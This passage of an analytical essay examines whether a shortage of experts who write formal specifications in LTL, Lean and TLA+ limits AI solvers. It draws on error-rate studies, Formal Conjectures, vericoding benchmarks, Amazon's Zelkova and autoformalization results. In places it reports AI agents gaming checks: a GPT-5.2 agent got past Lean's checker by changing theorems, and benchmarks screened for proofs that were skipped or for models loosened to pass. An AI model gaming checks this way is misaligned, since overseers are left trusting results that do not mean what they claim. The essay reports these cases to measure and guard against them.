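Experience helps. The students who had no lecture on LTL got about two-thirds of their formulas wrong, while the researchers got about a quarter wrong. In the older Z experiments that Siu and colleagues summarise, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly.

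The researchers in these studies did not necessarily write specifications every week. All 29 had seen LTL before, but Greenman and colleagues deliberately did not ask how expert they were, partly to avoid lowering their confidence. A TLA+ engineer with five years' practice might make far fewer mistakes.

That engineer would probably still make some mistakes. The LTL research began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk and nobody noticed, though some of the audience knew LTL. *Little Tricky Logic* also seems to contain a slip. It describes the formula `always(red) until (not red)` as impossible to satisfy, but a light that is off in the first state satisfies it, because the part after `until` is then true immediately and the part before it never has to hold.

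Engineers should also make fewer errors at work than participants made in these tests. The participants answered abstract questions and could not check what their formulas meant, whereas an engineer can run a model checker, look at examples and have colleagues review the result. Krishnamurthi and Nelson recommend writing down examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour before writing the specification. An example in which the light flashes twice would expose the "exactly once" error. Running the model checker is less reliable, because a program that contains the same misunderstanding as the formula will pass the check.

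Length, however, makes errors more likely. The LTL questions each needed one line, but a real specification may have dozens of conditions, any of which can be wrong. Suppose that a specification has ten conditions and that people get each one wrong 28 per cent of the time, as the researchers did. If the errors were independent, only 4 per cent of specifications would be entirely right. This estimate is too pessimistic even for unaided work, because the same people tend to repeat the same mistake, which leaves more specifications with no errors. In the follow-up tests, 14 people made all 24 of the "exactly once" errors.

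Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of length or complexity on how accurately people read specifications. Their longest specification had only 49 symbols, so the result is weak evidence about specifications that run to several pages. The bugs that Goldweber and colleagues found in real verified systems are better evidence that long specifications by experts contain errors.

None of the experiments used Lean, Rocq or TLA+. TLA+ has its own versions of `always` and `eventually`, so some of the LTL errors could occur there too. A mathematician stating a theorem in Lean would face other difficulties, such as choosing the right library definition, and the LTL error rates are weak evidence about those.

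### Ranges for q and w

In the formula for the posing rate, q is the share of specifications that are faithful and w is the hours each one takes. The experiments measured something like q for one-line formulas that people wrote without help. This share was 0.34 to 0.37 for novices, 0.53 to 0.79 for students with more training, and 0.66 to 0.72 for the researchers and symposium group.

For a complete specification that its author has tested and a colleague has reviewed, q has to be a guess. A reasonable range is 0.3 to 0.9, with 0.6 in the middle. With ten independent conditions, q values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 correspond to error rates of about 11, 5 and 1 per cent per condition after checking. Checking would have to catch more than four in five errors to reduce the researchers' 28 per cent to 5 per cent. A single reviewer who caught half of the errors would leave 14 per cent, and q would be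 only about 0.22. Three reviewers, each catching half of the remaining errors, would raise q to 0.7. A q of 0.6 therefore assumes either several reviewers or much better ones than the people in the capture-the-flag experiment.

There is even less evidence for w. The 57 students took a median of 93 minutes to answer 19 questions, or about five minutes each, including any time away from the page. Ten of the symposium group answered 15 questions in 15 minutes. At five minutes each, ten conditions would take less than an hour to write. Nearly all of w must therefore be time spent finding out what people want, building definitions and checking the result, which none of these experiments timed.

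A range of 4 to 100 hours seems defensible, with the 20 hours of the earlier example in the middle. The low end is about the half-day that the programmer Rico spent on his algorithm. The high end is a guess at how long a careful specification with several outside reviews might take.

The table applies these values to the middle estimate of 2,700 specification writers, each working 500 hours a year, with one solver run per specification. It pairs quick work with a low q and slow work with a high q because checking takes time. The last column shows how much damage each unfaithful result would have to do to cancel the benefit of the faithful ones, as a multiple of the value of one good solution.

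| Way of working | q | w (hours) | Faithful problems a year | Unfaithful problems a year | Damage that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.3 | 4 | 101,000 | 236,000 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 20 | 40,500 | 27,000 | 1.5 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 100 | 12,000 | 1,350 | 9 |

If q and w varied separately, the posing rate could be anywhere from about 4,000 to 304,000 faithful problems a year. Uncertainty about w accounts for a factor of 25 in that range, and uncertainty about q for only a factor of three. Timing experts as they write real specifications would therefore narrow the estimate more than another test of their accuracy.

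Quick work produces the largest number of faithful problems in the table, about eight times as many as careful work. It also produces more than two unfaithful problems for every faithful one, and the solver's proofs would look equally good for both. An employer who judged specification writers by the number of proved results would reward those who work quickly.

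## Solvers that already accept only formal problems

Some solvers already accept only formal input, and several public collections hold formal problems that any AI system can attempt. Both are similar enough to a formal-only interface to show whether posing problems or solving them limits output more.

### A public queue of open problems

Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures is a collection of mathematical statements in Lean, most of them without a proof. Anyone can propose a statement, and any AI system can try to prove or disprove it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper that describes the collection, counts 7,559 statements. Of these, 1,642 are open problems and 2,923 are problems that mathematicians have solved on paper. Most of the rest check that the definitions behave as they should.

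The collection opened to the public in May 2025, so by autumn 2026 it had grown by an average of at most about 445 statements a month. By autumn 2025 it had 43 contributors, some of whom had never used Lean before. The 2026 paper's acknowledgements name about 60 contributors besides its authors, and the full list is longer.

If those 60 people had written all 4,565 open and solved problems, each would have written about 54 a year. The true average is lower, because the authors and other contributors wrote some too. In the earlier invented example, an expert spent 500 hours a year writing 25 specifications, or 20 hours each. Few contributors to an open-source project can give it that much time, so a statement of this kind still probably takes well under 20 hours. AI tools account for part of the speed, since contributors now use them for most new submissions.

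Solvers have been slower. The paper includes a fixed list of 100 open problems, drawn at random, so that others can measure progress. Three AI systems solved none of them in the first, fairly cheap runs. Seventeen have since been reclassified as solved. Thirteen have a formal proof, one follows from another new result, and three turned out to have been settled in print already. One of the three systems, AlphaProof Nexus, which combines a language model with a specialised prover, later worked through the whole collection and solved several open problems, nine of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Even among the problems people have solved on paper, only 42 per cent have a known formal proof.

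Computing costs do not limit the solvers. AlphaProof Nexus cost up to $100 a problem in one of the paper's tests, and at that price attempting all 1,642 open problems would cost about $164,000. In the formula, the solver's capacity S already exceeds the supply of problems P, but s, the share it solves, is low.

A single formal statement can still be very valuable. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The Lean version of the proof used the statement already in Formal Conjectures, with only details such as notation changed. Contributors had written that statement before there was a proof to check, so nobody could suspect OpenAI of wording it to suit the proof.

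### Wrong statements and how people find them

Contributors have corrected 291 statements that did not say what they were meant to. *Formal Conjectures* sorts them by cause:

| Cause | Example | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Misstating the source | Leaving out a condition | 140 |
| Misjudging how Lean defines something | Forgetting that its natural numbers include zero | 103 |
| Missing an unwritten convention | Not limiting a claim to large numbers | 23 |
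| An error in repeating the problem in print | "Equal to" for "at most" | 15 |
| Misjudging Lean's grammar | A misplaced bracket | 9 |
| A mathematical error in the source | A missing upper limit | 1 |

One of the 103 errors concerned polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The contributor required every coefficient to be odd, as the English statement does. But Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of the variable, and the coefficients above its highest power are zero, which is even. No polynomial met the condition, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been true simply because there were none.

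People introduced about 87 per cent of the errors while translating an accurate, explicit source. Wayne and many of the Dafny users described the reverse in industry, where people often do not know what they want to specify. Mathematicians have usually settled that before anyone starts writing Lean, so for their problems specification literacy matters more than finding out what people want.

The 291 corrections are about 4 per cent of the collection, but they include only errors that somebody noticed. The paper also reports an audit of another random sample of 100 statements, all from outside the open problems, which found 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals. Four were impossible to prove as written. Only three were weaker than intended, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

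At most 86 per cent of the sampled statements were faithful, which is near the top of the range of 0.3 to 0.9 assumed earlier for q. However, the sample makes the collection look better than it is, because 43 of the 100 were test statements or basic facts about definitions, nearly all of which have proofs. If all 14 errors were among the 50 research problems in the sample, q for those problems would be 0.72.

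The collection reaches this level with a lot of checking. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review each contribution, and language models compare the formal statement with its source. Contributors also write small tests. For a new definition of a prime-like number, they might prove that 7 qualifies and 8 does not. Tests and basic facts about definitions make up 36 per cent of the statements, so contributors write more than one of these for every two problems.

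Provers also find errors. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove statements in the collection, and most of those it settles turn out to be faulty when people inspect them. The problems are supposed to be hard, so if a machine quickly settles one that mathematicians have failed to solve for 50 years, somebody probably wrote it down wrongly. A quick proof gives no such warning to an engineer who wants to prove that a sorting program works, because she expects the proof to be quick.

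A solver can give a useless answer even when the formal statement is correct. If the task is to find which numbers have a certain property, the solver can reply "the set of numbers with that property", and Lean will accept it. The repository page for *Formal Conjectures* gives this example and leaves it to others to judge whether an answer is meaningful.

### Erdős problems in Lean

Nearly half of the collection's statements come from problems that Erdős posed. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of these problems, and *Erdős problems in the AI era* charts its database. On 17 October 2026 the database held 1,221 problems, of which 576 were resolved and 318 had a solution in Lean. A solution in Lean includes a formal statement of the problem, so at least 26 per cent of the problems have a formal statement.

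The true share is probably much higher. Formal Conjectures has 2,770 statements of open or solved Erdős problems, more than two for every problem in the database, though one problem can lead to several statements. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* gives a more direct figure for open problems, reporting that Formal Conjectures already had statements of 50 of the 68 in its test, or 74 per cent. Bloom chose the 68 for their interest and difficulty, and volunteers may have formalized such problems first, so the share among all open problems may be lower.

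Even "open" has to be defined. Huschenbeth (2026), in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, asked which of the database's labels should count towards a target for the open problems. The website uses its colour for open problems on some with labels such as "falsifiable", which means that a single counterexample could refute the claim.

Epoch AI, a well-known research organisation that measures AI progress, had an AI system write the 18 missing statements, which are short. It describes them as fairly simple and says they have passed its initial review, but it warns that its staff are not Lean experts and is still looking for experts to check them.

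But solving the problems was by far the greater difficulty in this test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five AI systems up to $300 a problem. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, solved two of the 68 problems (3 per cent).

It can also be hard to separate stating a problem from solving it, as with Erdős problem 728. The problem asks about whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The sum a + b must exceed n by more than a multiple of the logarithm of n. The published version set no upper limit on the excess, so it had a trivial answer. If a equals n, the two products are identical, and b can be as large as needed. The corrected version adds an upper limit that generally rules out this answer.

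*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the problem as the first Erdős problem recognised as solved autonomously by an AI system, with no earlier solution found in print. Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, on 4 January 2026. Two days later, Aristotle produced another formal proof based on a response from a second AI, GPT-5.2 Pro. Problem #728 is also the only problem in the table above whose source contained a mathematical error. Without the correction, the solver could have received the same credit by setting a equal to n.

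Erdős problem 124 was a luckier case. The Lean statement contained an unintended extra condition, and a proof that relied on it would have been less general than the original question required. Aristotle's proof happened not to use the condition, so it also settled the intended problem.

### Programs from supplied specifications

Open conjectures are a harsh test of solvers because people have already failed to settle them. Ordinary programming tasks are closer to what most users would want. *A benchmark for vericoding* presents 12,504 formal specifications of such tasks, 6,174 of them new or newly translated.

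Some of the specifications came from existing tests of formal verification. AI wrote others from Python exercises and the documentation of mathematical software. Language models then translated specifications between Dafny, Lean and Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. After removing faulty tasks, the researchers gave nine models the specifications without an English description. Each model had to write both the program and the proof. If the checker rejected its answer, the model received the error messages and could try again, usually with a limit of five attempts in total. A separate script checked for cheating, such as an instruction to skip the proof.

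| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Rust, with Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The right-hand column shows the benchmark's best-known figures, but a user with one model would have got the results in the middle column. The researchers suggest that Lean came last because models had trained more on proofs of mathematical theorems than on proofs about code. The Lean row also leaves out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, of which the nine models together solved 41.8 per cent. The higher score fits the earlier point that a specification that requires too little is easier to satisfy.

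In a smaller comparison, the researchers added English descriptions to the formal specifications, and the models did no better. Once someone has written a formal specification, solvers seem to do about as well without an English description.

The success rates overstate the useful output. The researchers inspected five successful answers for each language and source, and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were bad translations. Other specifications, such as those in *Vero*, don't include speed requirements. *P³* (2026), a study of AI agents that write verified Lean programs, notes that agents can sometimes satisfy such specifications with programs far too slow to use.

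By 2026 the best results were much higher, at least for proofs. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that an agent built on Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 proof tasks in a set drawn from Lean software projects, at a cost of $111. Under a stricter rule about which axioms a proof may use, it solved 96. Results also depended heavily on the software around the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent solved all 100 tasks through one coding program and about 70 through another.

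Other 2026 results are far lower. VeriContest is a set of Rust problems with expert-reviewed specifications. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports a success rate of 92.18 per cent for writing the program from an English description but 13.95 per cent for completing a Verus proof of a given program, and calls proof generation "the bottleneck". *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, on another Lean benchmark, a specialised prover completed 54 per cent of the correctness proofs when given the specification and a working program. Leading general-purpose models completed at most 23.6 per cent.

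These tests differ too much in language, difficulty and number of attempts to form a single trend. An older set of Dafny tasks, in which a model only has to supply the missing proof hints, allows a fairer comparison. The best model solved 68 per cent of these tasks in June 2024 and 89 per cent about a year later.

Where solvers succeed, solving a problem already costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to write the specification. The 100 Lean proofs cost about a dollar each. If an expert earns $100 an hour and spends 20 hours on a specification, writing it costs $2,000. The cost of solving would matter only if many people were writing specifications.

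Good specifications are scarce enough to affect research on the solvers themselves. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) set out to measure newer models on high-quality Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark. It kept only 423 of them and excluded the other Lean collections because of their specifications.

### Amazon's access policies

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, sends solvers far more problems than any of these projects does. Its customers control who can reach their data with access policies, which are lists of rules that allow or deny requests. The rules interact, so a customer who reads them one at a time cannot tell whether strangers can reach the data.

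Amazon's policy checker, Zelkova, does not require customers to write any logic. A fixed program translates the policy into a formula that is true of exactly the requests the policy allows. It translates the question, such as whether the policy allows public access, into a second formula. An SMT solver, which searches for values that make a formula true, then looks for a request that satisfies both. In this example, the policy allows public access if the solver finds such a request, and does not if the solver proves that none exists.

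Experts still had to decide what "public" means. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024), in *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*, explain that Zelkova counts a policy as public if, among other conditions, it allows access from more than a set number of internet addresses. Somebody at Amazon had to choose that number and express the rule in logic, but the same definition then works for every customer.

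Yes-or-no questions still require the customer to know what to ask. A later tool, Access Analyzer, removes this requirement too. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* explains that few customers have the skill to specify security properties formally, so the tool finds properties that are true of a policy and the customer says which ones they intended.

Suppose that a hospital keeps scans online. Its policy allows any request from its main or guest network and any request from a research partner, but it denies requests from the guest network unless they come from staff. The tool can divide all possible requests by the networks and people that the policy mentions, then ask the solver about each combination:

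| Request comes from | Staff | Research partner | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main network | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Guest network | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| Elsewhere | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

It then merges the results into short findings: anyone on the main network can see the scans, staff can see them from the guest network, and the partner can see them from elsewhere. The first finding may surprise the hospital and lead it to change its policy. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues describe the method behind these summaries in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*. The hospital's administrator only has to recognise what is wrong. In the experiments on temporal logic, people also found that much easier than writing formulas.

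Zelkova's developers say in a talk, *Zelkova*, that it processes over a billion queries a day, five years after its launch. Whalen gives the same figure in *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale*, but for all of Amazon's use of such solvers, including checks on networks, code and hardware. Either way, the total is about 365 billion queries a year.

Amazon does not publish how many people wrote the encodings. The Access Analyzer paper has 18 authors, which suggests a small team but does not establish its size. A deliberately high guess is 100 people working full time for ten years, or about two million hours. At 20 hours per specification, they could have written 100,000 specifications, and the reuse factor would be 3.65 million a year.

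Many of those queries give no new information, however. Amazon rechecks policies when nothing has changed, and one summary for a customer can take many queries. If only one query in 1,000 gave a customer a new and useful answer, the reuse factor would be 3,650, or higher if the team were smaller.

This success depends on the input already being formal, which most requests are not. Amazon's customers write their access policies themselves, in a small language with exact rules. A fixed program can translate such a policy without modeling the person who wrote it, so the method would suit a restricted system very well. It would not help the hospital specify a drug pump, because no policy language for drug pumps exists.

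### Twenty-two million implications

The Equational Theories Project reached a comparable reuse factor in pure mathematics. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) describe an online collaboration of more than 50 people that began in September 2024. The participants studied magmas. A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two members to give a member of the set. The whole numbers with addition are an example. A magma may satisfy laws such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, which means that order does not matter.

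There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. For each ordered pair of different laws, the project asked whether every magma that satisfies the first must also satisfy the second, which gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. Nobody had to write these individually, because once the Lean code defined a magma and what it means to satisfy a law, a program could generate every question from the list of laws.

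The contributors settled all 22 million implications from 10,657 proved ones and 586,925 refuted ones by using two rules. First, if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Second, a true implication stays true if the order of the operation is reversed in both laws. Programs outside Lean worked out the consequences, because putting all 22 million into Lean as separate theorems would have taken too long.

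The reuse factor therefore depends on what counts as a useful run. There were 4,693 questions per law, but only about 127 Lean theorems per law. These figures count each law as a handwritten specification, although a program can also list the laws. If only the general definitions count as handwritten, the reuse factor is in the millions.

Almost all of the seven months went into solving. Automated provers and searches through small magmas quickly settled most of the questions, but about two dozen each needed their own delicate construction. The hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. In the version of the problem limited to finite magmas, the project settled everything except one implication and its mirror image.

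Most of the 22 million answers have little value individually. They are useful as a map of how the laws relate and as a source of surprises, such as new kinds of algebraic structure. They are worth less than 22 million entries in Formal Conjectures would be, so a high reuse factor usually comes with a lower average value per result.

### Shared templates and new definitions

In all these cases, people supplied a formal framework and a machine searched for answers within it. The cases differ in how much new formal writing each new problem requires.

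| Case | Formal writing by people | Problems | Reuse factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal Conjectures | 7,559 statements | 4,565 open or solved problems | 0.6 |
| Equational Theories Project, theorems in Lean | 4,694 laws | 597,582 theorems | 127 |
| Equational Theories Project, all questions | 4,694 laws | 22,028,942 questions | 4,693 |
| Amazon, cautious guess | 100,000 specifications | 365 million useful queries a year | 3,650 |

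The figure for Formal Conjectures is below one because people write tests and supporting facts as well as problems. They have also had to write 251 files of definitions and results that Mathlib lacks. A conjecture about the geometry of curved spaces may need definitions that no other problem in the collection uses, whereas Amazon needs no new definitions to serve its next customer.

Some problems use the same basic concepts but cannot share a template. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests language models on conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. An AI agent wrote the 500 Lean statements, and the researchers dropped eight for technical reasons. They consider the risk of error relatively low because the statements mostly involve whole numbers and simple operations, without long chains of definitions. Each statement therefore takes less work, but the reuse factor is still one because each conjecture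 needed its own.

Solving limits output more than writing specifications does for open conjectures, the hardest equational implications and many of the 2026 program proofs. That no longer seems true for the kind of Lean task that an agent can finish for a dollar. For Amazon's routine policy checks, the solver is good enough and customers supply plenty of policies, but the scarcity of experts limits the kinds of question it can answer. Whalen adds that some of Amazon's other work, on code and hardware, is at the limit of what current solvers can do.

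A far stronger solver could quickly change the result for open conjectures. If it settled all 1,642 open problems in Formal Conjectures within a week, it would then have to wait for new ones. Contributors have added roughly 1,200 a year, so the solver would be idle most of the time unless they sped up. They might well speed up, since more mathematicians would learn to write formal statements if a reliable answer followed within days. No existing queue shows how large that response would be, because no solver has ever emptied a queue of problems this hard.

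A stronger solver would also weaken one of the best checks on formal statements, which is that people suspect an error when a famous problem is answered quickly. If the solver routinely answered famous problems quickly, an answer to a faulty statement would look like another success, and finding the fault would depend on people who can read Lean.

The high reuse factors also do not settle how widely templates could be reused, because Amazon and the Equational Theories Project both picked subjects that suited the method. Bolan and colleagues say they chose theirs partly for that reason. The projects show that one good template can supply a solver with problems for years, but they leave open how many of the problems people care about fit such a template, and how many experts it would take to find out.

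## Letting machines write the specifications

Where no template exists, a separate AI could translate a user's ordinary English request into a formal specification in Lean or TLA+ and pass only the specification to the restricted system. If this translation, called autoformalization, were reliable, the number of people who can write formal languages would matter far less. It is therefore the most serious challenge to the idea that a shortage of experts caps the output of restricted AI.

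### From a request to a formal statement

To translate a request into a specification, a language model first writes a draft, often after looking up definitions in a library. Lean then type-checks the draft, which means checking that every name exists and that the parts fit together, and the model revises it until Lean reports no errors. A second model, which hasn't seen the request, translates the specification back into English, and a person or another model compares that translation with the request. Finally, someone tests the specification on examples whose answers they already know.

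Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, describe a mistake that could get through most of these steps. A textbook theorem says that a nonempty set of square matrices (grids of numbers) contains the identity matrix if the set is closed under products and inverses. In simplified form, an AI agent translated it like this:

```
theorem identity_in_set {n : ℕ}
    (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
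    (nonempty : G.Nonempty)
    (products : ∀ A ∈ G, ∀ B ∈ G, A * B ∈ G)
    (inverses : ∀ A ∈ G, A⁻¹ ∈ G) :
    1 ∈ G := by sorry
```

The word `sorry` stands in for the missing proof. Lean accepts the statement, and an English version of it would probably read just like the original. But the textbook implicitly assumed that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so that the operation always has a result. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity, which makes the formal theorem false. Trying the theorem on the zero matrix would have revealed the fault, but one of three human reviewers and one of two AI judges gave the translation 10 out of 10.

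| Step | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Type-checking | Unknown names, bad grammar, parts that don't fit together | Any well-formed statement that means something else |
| Translating back and comparing | Missing conditions and altered conclusions that show in the wording | Differences hidden in library definitions, and ambiguities that both models resolve in the same wrong way |
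| Testing on examples | Conditions that wrongly allow or exclude a tested case | Faults in cases nobody tried |
| Trying to prove and disprove the statement | Contradictory conditions and trivial claims | Faults in statements too hard for the prover |
| Comparing several translations | Differences in meaning between versions | Mistakes that every version shares |

Software can compare two translations by trying to prove each from the other. Zhang and colleagues did this for 183 pairs of translations that their AI judges had accepted, and found proofs in both directions for 113. The other 70 pairs may also be equivalent, because the software stops after a limited search.

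### Accepted by Lean, and faithful

Zhang and colleagues had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They counted how many translations Lean accepted, and how many of the accepted translations were also graded as faithful by two AI judges. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the two newest models.

| System | Accepted by Lean | Also judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
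| GPT-5.2 as an agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Lean's acceptance was a poor guide to whether the GPT-5.2 agent's translations were faithful. Letting GPT-5.2 see Lean's error messages, with no other tools, raised the number of translations that Lean accepted from 54 to 203, but the number judged faithful rose only from 45 to 127. Some repairs got past Lean by changing the theorem. One textbook condition required a function to turn every loop into a loop that can shrink to a point. The agent wrote that for every loop there is *some* loop that can shrink, which is true of any function, because the second loop need not be the one the function produces. Long runs with the type-checker were less likely to give a faithful translation, with a rate of 83 per cent for runs of one or two steps and 11.5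 per cent for runs of 19 to 24 steps.

The judges made mistakes too, mostly by rejecting good translations. Human reviewers confirmed about 96 per cent of the judges' acceptances but only about 80 per cent of their rejections. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a second review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real errors in 4 of the 54 rejected translations. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. If about 4 per cent of those were wrong, as in the human audits, then 4 or 5 per cent of everything Lean accepted from these two models would be unfaithful. The researchers who wrote one-line formulas in temporal logic got 28 per cent wrong, although their task was different and they had no tools. The estimated error rate for the models may be too low, because they could have seen the textbooks in training and Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work.

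Textbook theorems mostly use standard definitions, but a research project needs many new ones. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains 197 statements from 18 Lean projects, often found by looking for corrections in a project's history. One theorem was about a series of random gains, like those of a gambler in a fair game. Each gain should become known only after its round, and should average zero given everything known before. The faulty version required each gain to be known before its round. A gain that is known in advance and averages zero must be zero, so the theorem covered only games in which nobody wins or loses anything.

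Qiu and colleagues asked six models whether each statement matched its source. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7 per cent of the time, while answering "no" every time would have scored 56 per cent. GPT-6 Astra supplied the reference answers, with a person settling the uncertain cases, so the score partly measures agreement between two OpenAI models. Even so, AI judges are not yet good enough to replace a human reader on research-level statements.

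### TLA+ from requests and from code

Translating a description of a software system has proved harder, at least for the models researchers have tested. In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) gave language models English descriptions of 100 systems and ran the model checker TLC on the results. Three leading models from 2025 wrote grammatical TLA+ 63 to 89 per cent of the time, but only 4 to 16 per cent of their specifications passed TLC. In nearly two-thirds of the failures, the specification was grammatical but used different names from the file that defines what TLC checks. The models had to guess those names, which partly explains the low pass rate. When the researchers supplied the names, the combined pass rate rose from 10 to 18.7 per cent.

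Eighteen of the 30 specifications that passed without help with the names meant little. Nine described systems that never left their starting state, and TLC checked the other nine only for whether each variable held the right kind of value, such as a number in a counter. That leaves 12 out of 300 attempts, or 4 per cent, in which TLC checked some real behaviour. Bisharat and colleagues also report a rate of 1.7 per cent from a stricter test, which replaces the checked property with `TRUE` and counts a pass as meaningful only if TLC then reports a failure. This figure deserves less weight, because every state satisfies `TRUE` and it is hard to see why TLC should report a failure for a meaningful specification.

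Newer models may well do much better. GPT-5.2, the only judge used, rated 21 per cent of its own Lean translations of textbook statements as faithful, compared with 83 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's.

The non-profit TLA+ Foundation held a challenge in 2025 for uses of generative AI with TLA+, and none of the three winning entries started from a user's request. According to the Foundation's *August 2025 Monthly Development Update* (2025), Specula came first by deriving specifications from source code. Andrew Helwer came second with a method that restricts a language model to grammatical TLA+, and Gregory Terzian came third by using TLA+ to guide the writing of Rust programs. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Specula at that stage still needed about an hour and a half of manual work to specify Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data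 consistent.

By July 2026 Specula ran without help. Its AI agents read a system's code, documentation and bug reports, and list the properties that the system seems meant to have, with evidence for each (Cheng, Su and colleagues, *Specula*, 2026). They then write a TLA+ model of the code and record what the real program does when it runs. If the program did something the model doesn't allow, the agents repair the model. An agent could cheat by making the model allow almost anything, so TLC, a model checker, also checks that the model never breaks the listed properties. When TLC finds a violation, the agents try to reproduce it in the real program.

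Cheng and colleagues ran Specula on 48 systems and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. They had reported 89 to developers, who had confirmed 68. A typical system took under four hours and cost $57, whereas the team had earlier spent months writing specifications of two systems by hand. On five systems, Specula scored 100 per cent on *SysMoBench* (2025), a test of how well TLA+ models describe existing code. The language model it used scored 81 per cent without Specula's tools and procedures.

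Specula's success depends on having an existing program to check against. When its agents tried to reproduce violations, 47.5 per cent were real bugs and 48.8 per cent were mistakes in the model or the properties. In one case, Specula wrongly ruled out two network gateways both being on standby, and it needed four counterexamples to reach a correct rule. Someone asking for a new program has no running code that could expose such a mistake. Specula therefore supports Drexler's point that old software can serve as a specification for its replacement, and shows that this can be done at low cost, but it is much weaker evidence about requests for new programs.

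### Reading in place of writing

If AI could reliably translate natural language into formal specifications, experts could read specifications instead of writing them. Kleppmann expects AI to help with this translation. He says that both reading and writing specifications still require expertise and careful thought. He calls the danger of losing subtleties in translation "a manageable risk", but gives no figures. The 2026 results support his view more strongly for textbook mathematics than for software.

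A September 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, reached a similar view of the skills people will need. *Specification Engineering*, the seminar report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, predicts that engineers will increasingly generate code from specifications, and that writing and maintaining good specifications "will become an essential skill for software engineers".

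One speaker, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed, doubted that the task was translation, because a request often lacks information that a specification needs. If nobody has decided what a drone should do when it loses contact, for example, even a perfect translator can only ask or guess. Castillo-Effen had given people and AI agents the same job of designing adaptable search-and-rescue drones. The agents produced well-formed documents, which he called "specifictions", that settled details too early and lost track of context. The results were preliminary and the agents are now old, but his objection doesn't depend on them.

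Nobody seems to have timed experts checking translated specifications, so any estimate of how translation affects the posing rate depends on an assumed reading time. Qiu and colleagues mention a theorem about Brownian motion, the random movement of particles, whose Lean version depends on 227 definitions and results. A tool narrowed these to 14 that a person has to check. At ten minutes each, checking all 227 would take about 38 hours, and checking the 14 would take about two hours and 20 minutes, so two hours seems a reasonable guess for checking a specification with good tools.

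The table below keeps the middle estimate of 2,700 experts, each working 500 hours a year. It assumes that the translator is right 80 per cent of the time, and that an expert accepts nine in ten faithful specifications and rejects half of the unfaithful ones. The solver can attempt 40 million problems a year, and each specification leads to one run. The last column is again in multiples of the value of one good solution.

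| Way of working | Expert hours per specification | Faithful problems a year | Unfaithful problems a year | Damage that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts write everything | 20 | 40,500 | 27,000 | 1.5 |
| Experts find out what people want and check the translation | 14 | 69,000 | 9,600 | 7.2 |
| Experts only check the translation | 2 | 486,000 | 67,500 | 7.2 |
| Nobody checks | 0 | 32,000,000 | 8,000,000 | 4 |

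If experts still have to spend 12 hours finding out what people want, as in the earlier example, the translator raises the posing rate by only about 70 per cent. If the translator can also handle those conversations, the rate rises twelvefold. The solver would still be more than 98 per cent idle, so the scarcity of experts would still limit output, though at a much higher level. If three times as many people can read specifications as can write them, the figure would be almost 1.5 million.

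A more accurate translator would mainly improve safety. If it were right 95 per cent of the time, experts who only checked its work would pass 577,000 faithful problems a year instead of 486,000, but the number of unfaithful ones they passed would fall from 67,500 to about 17,000.

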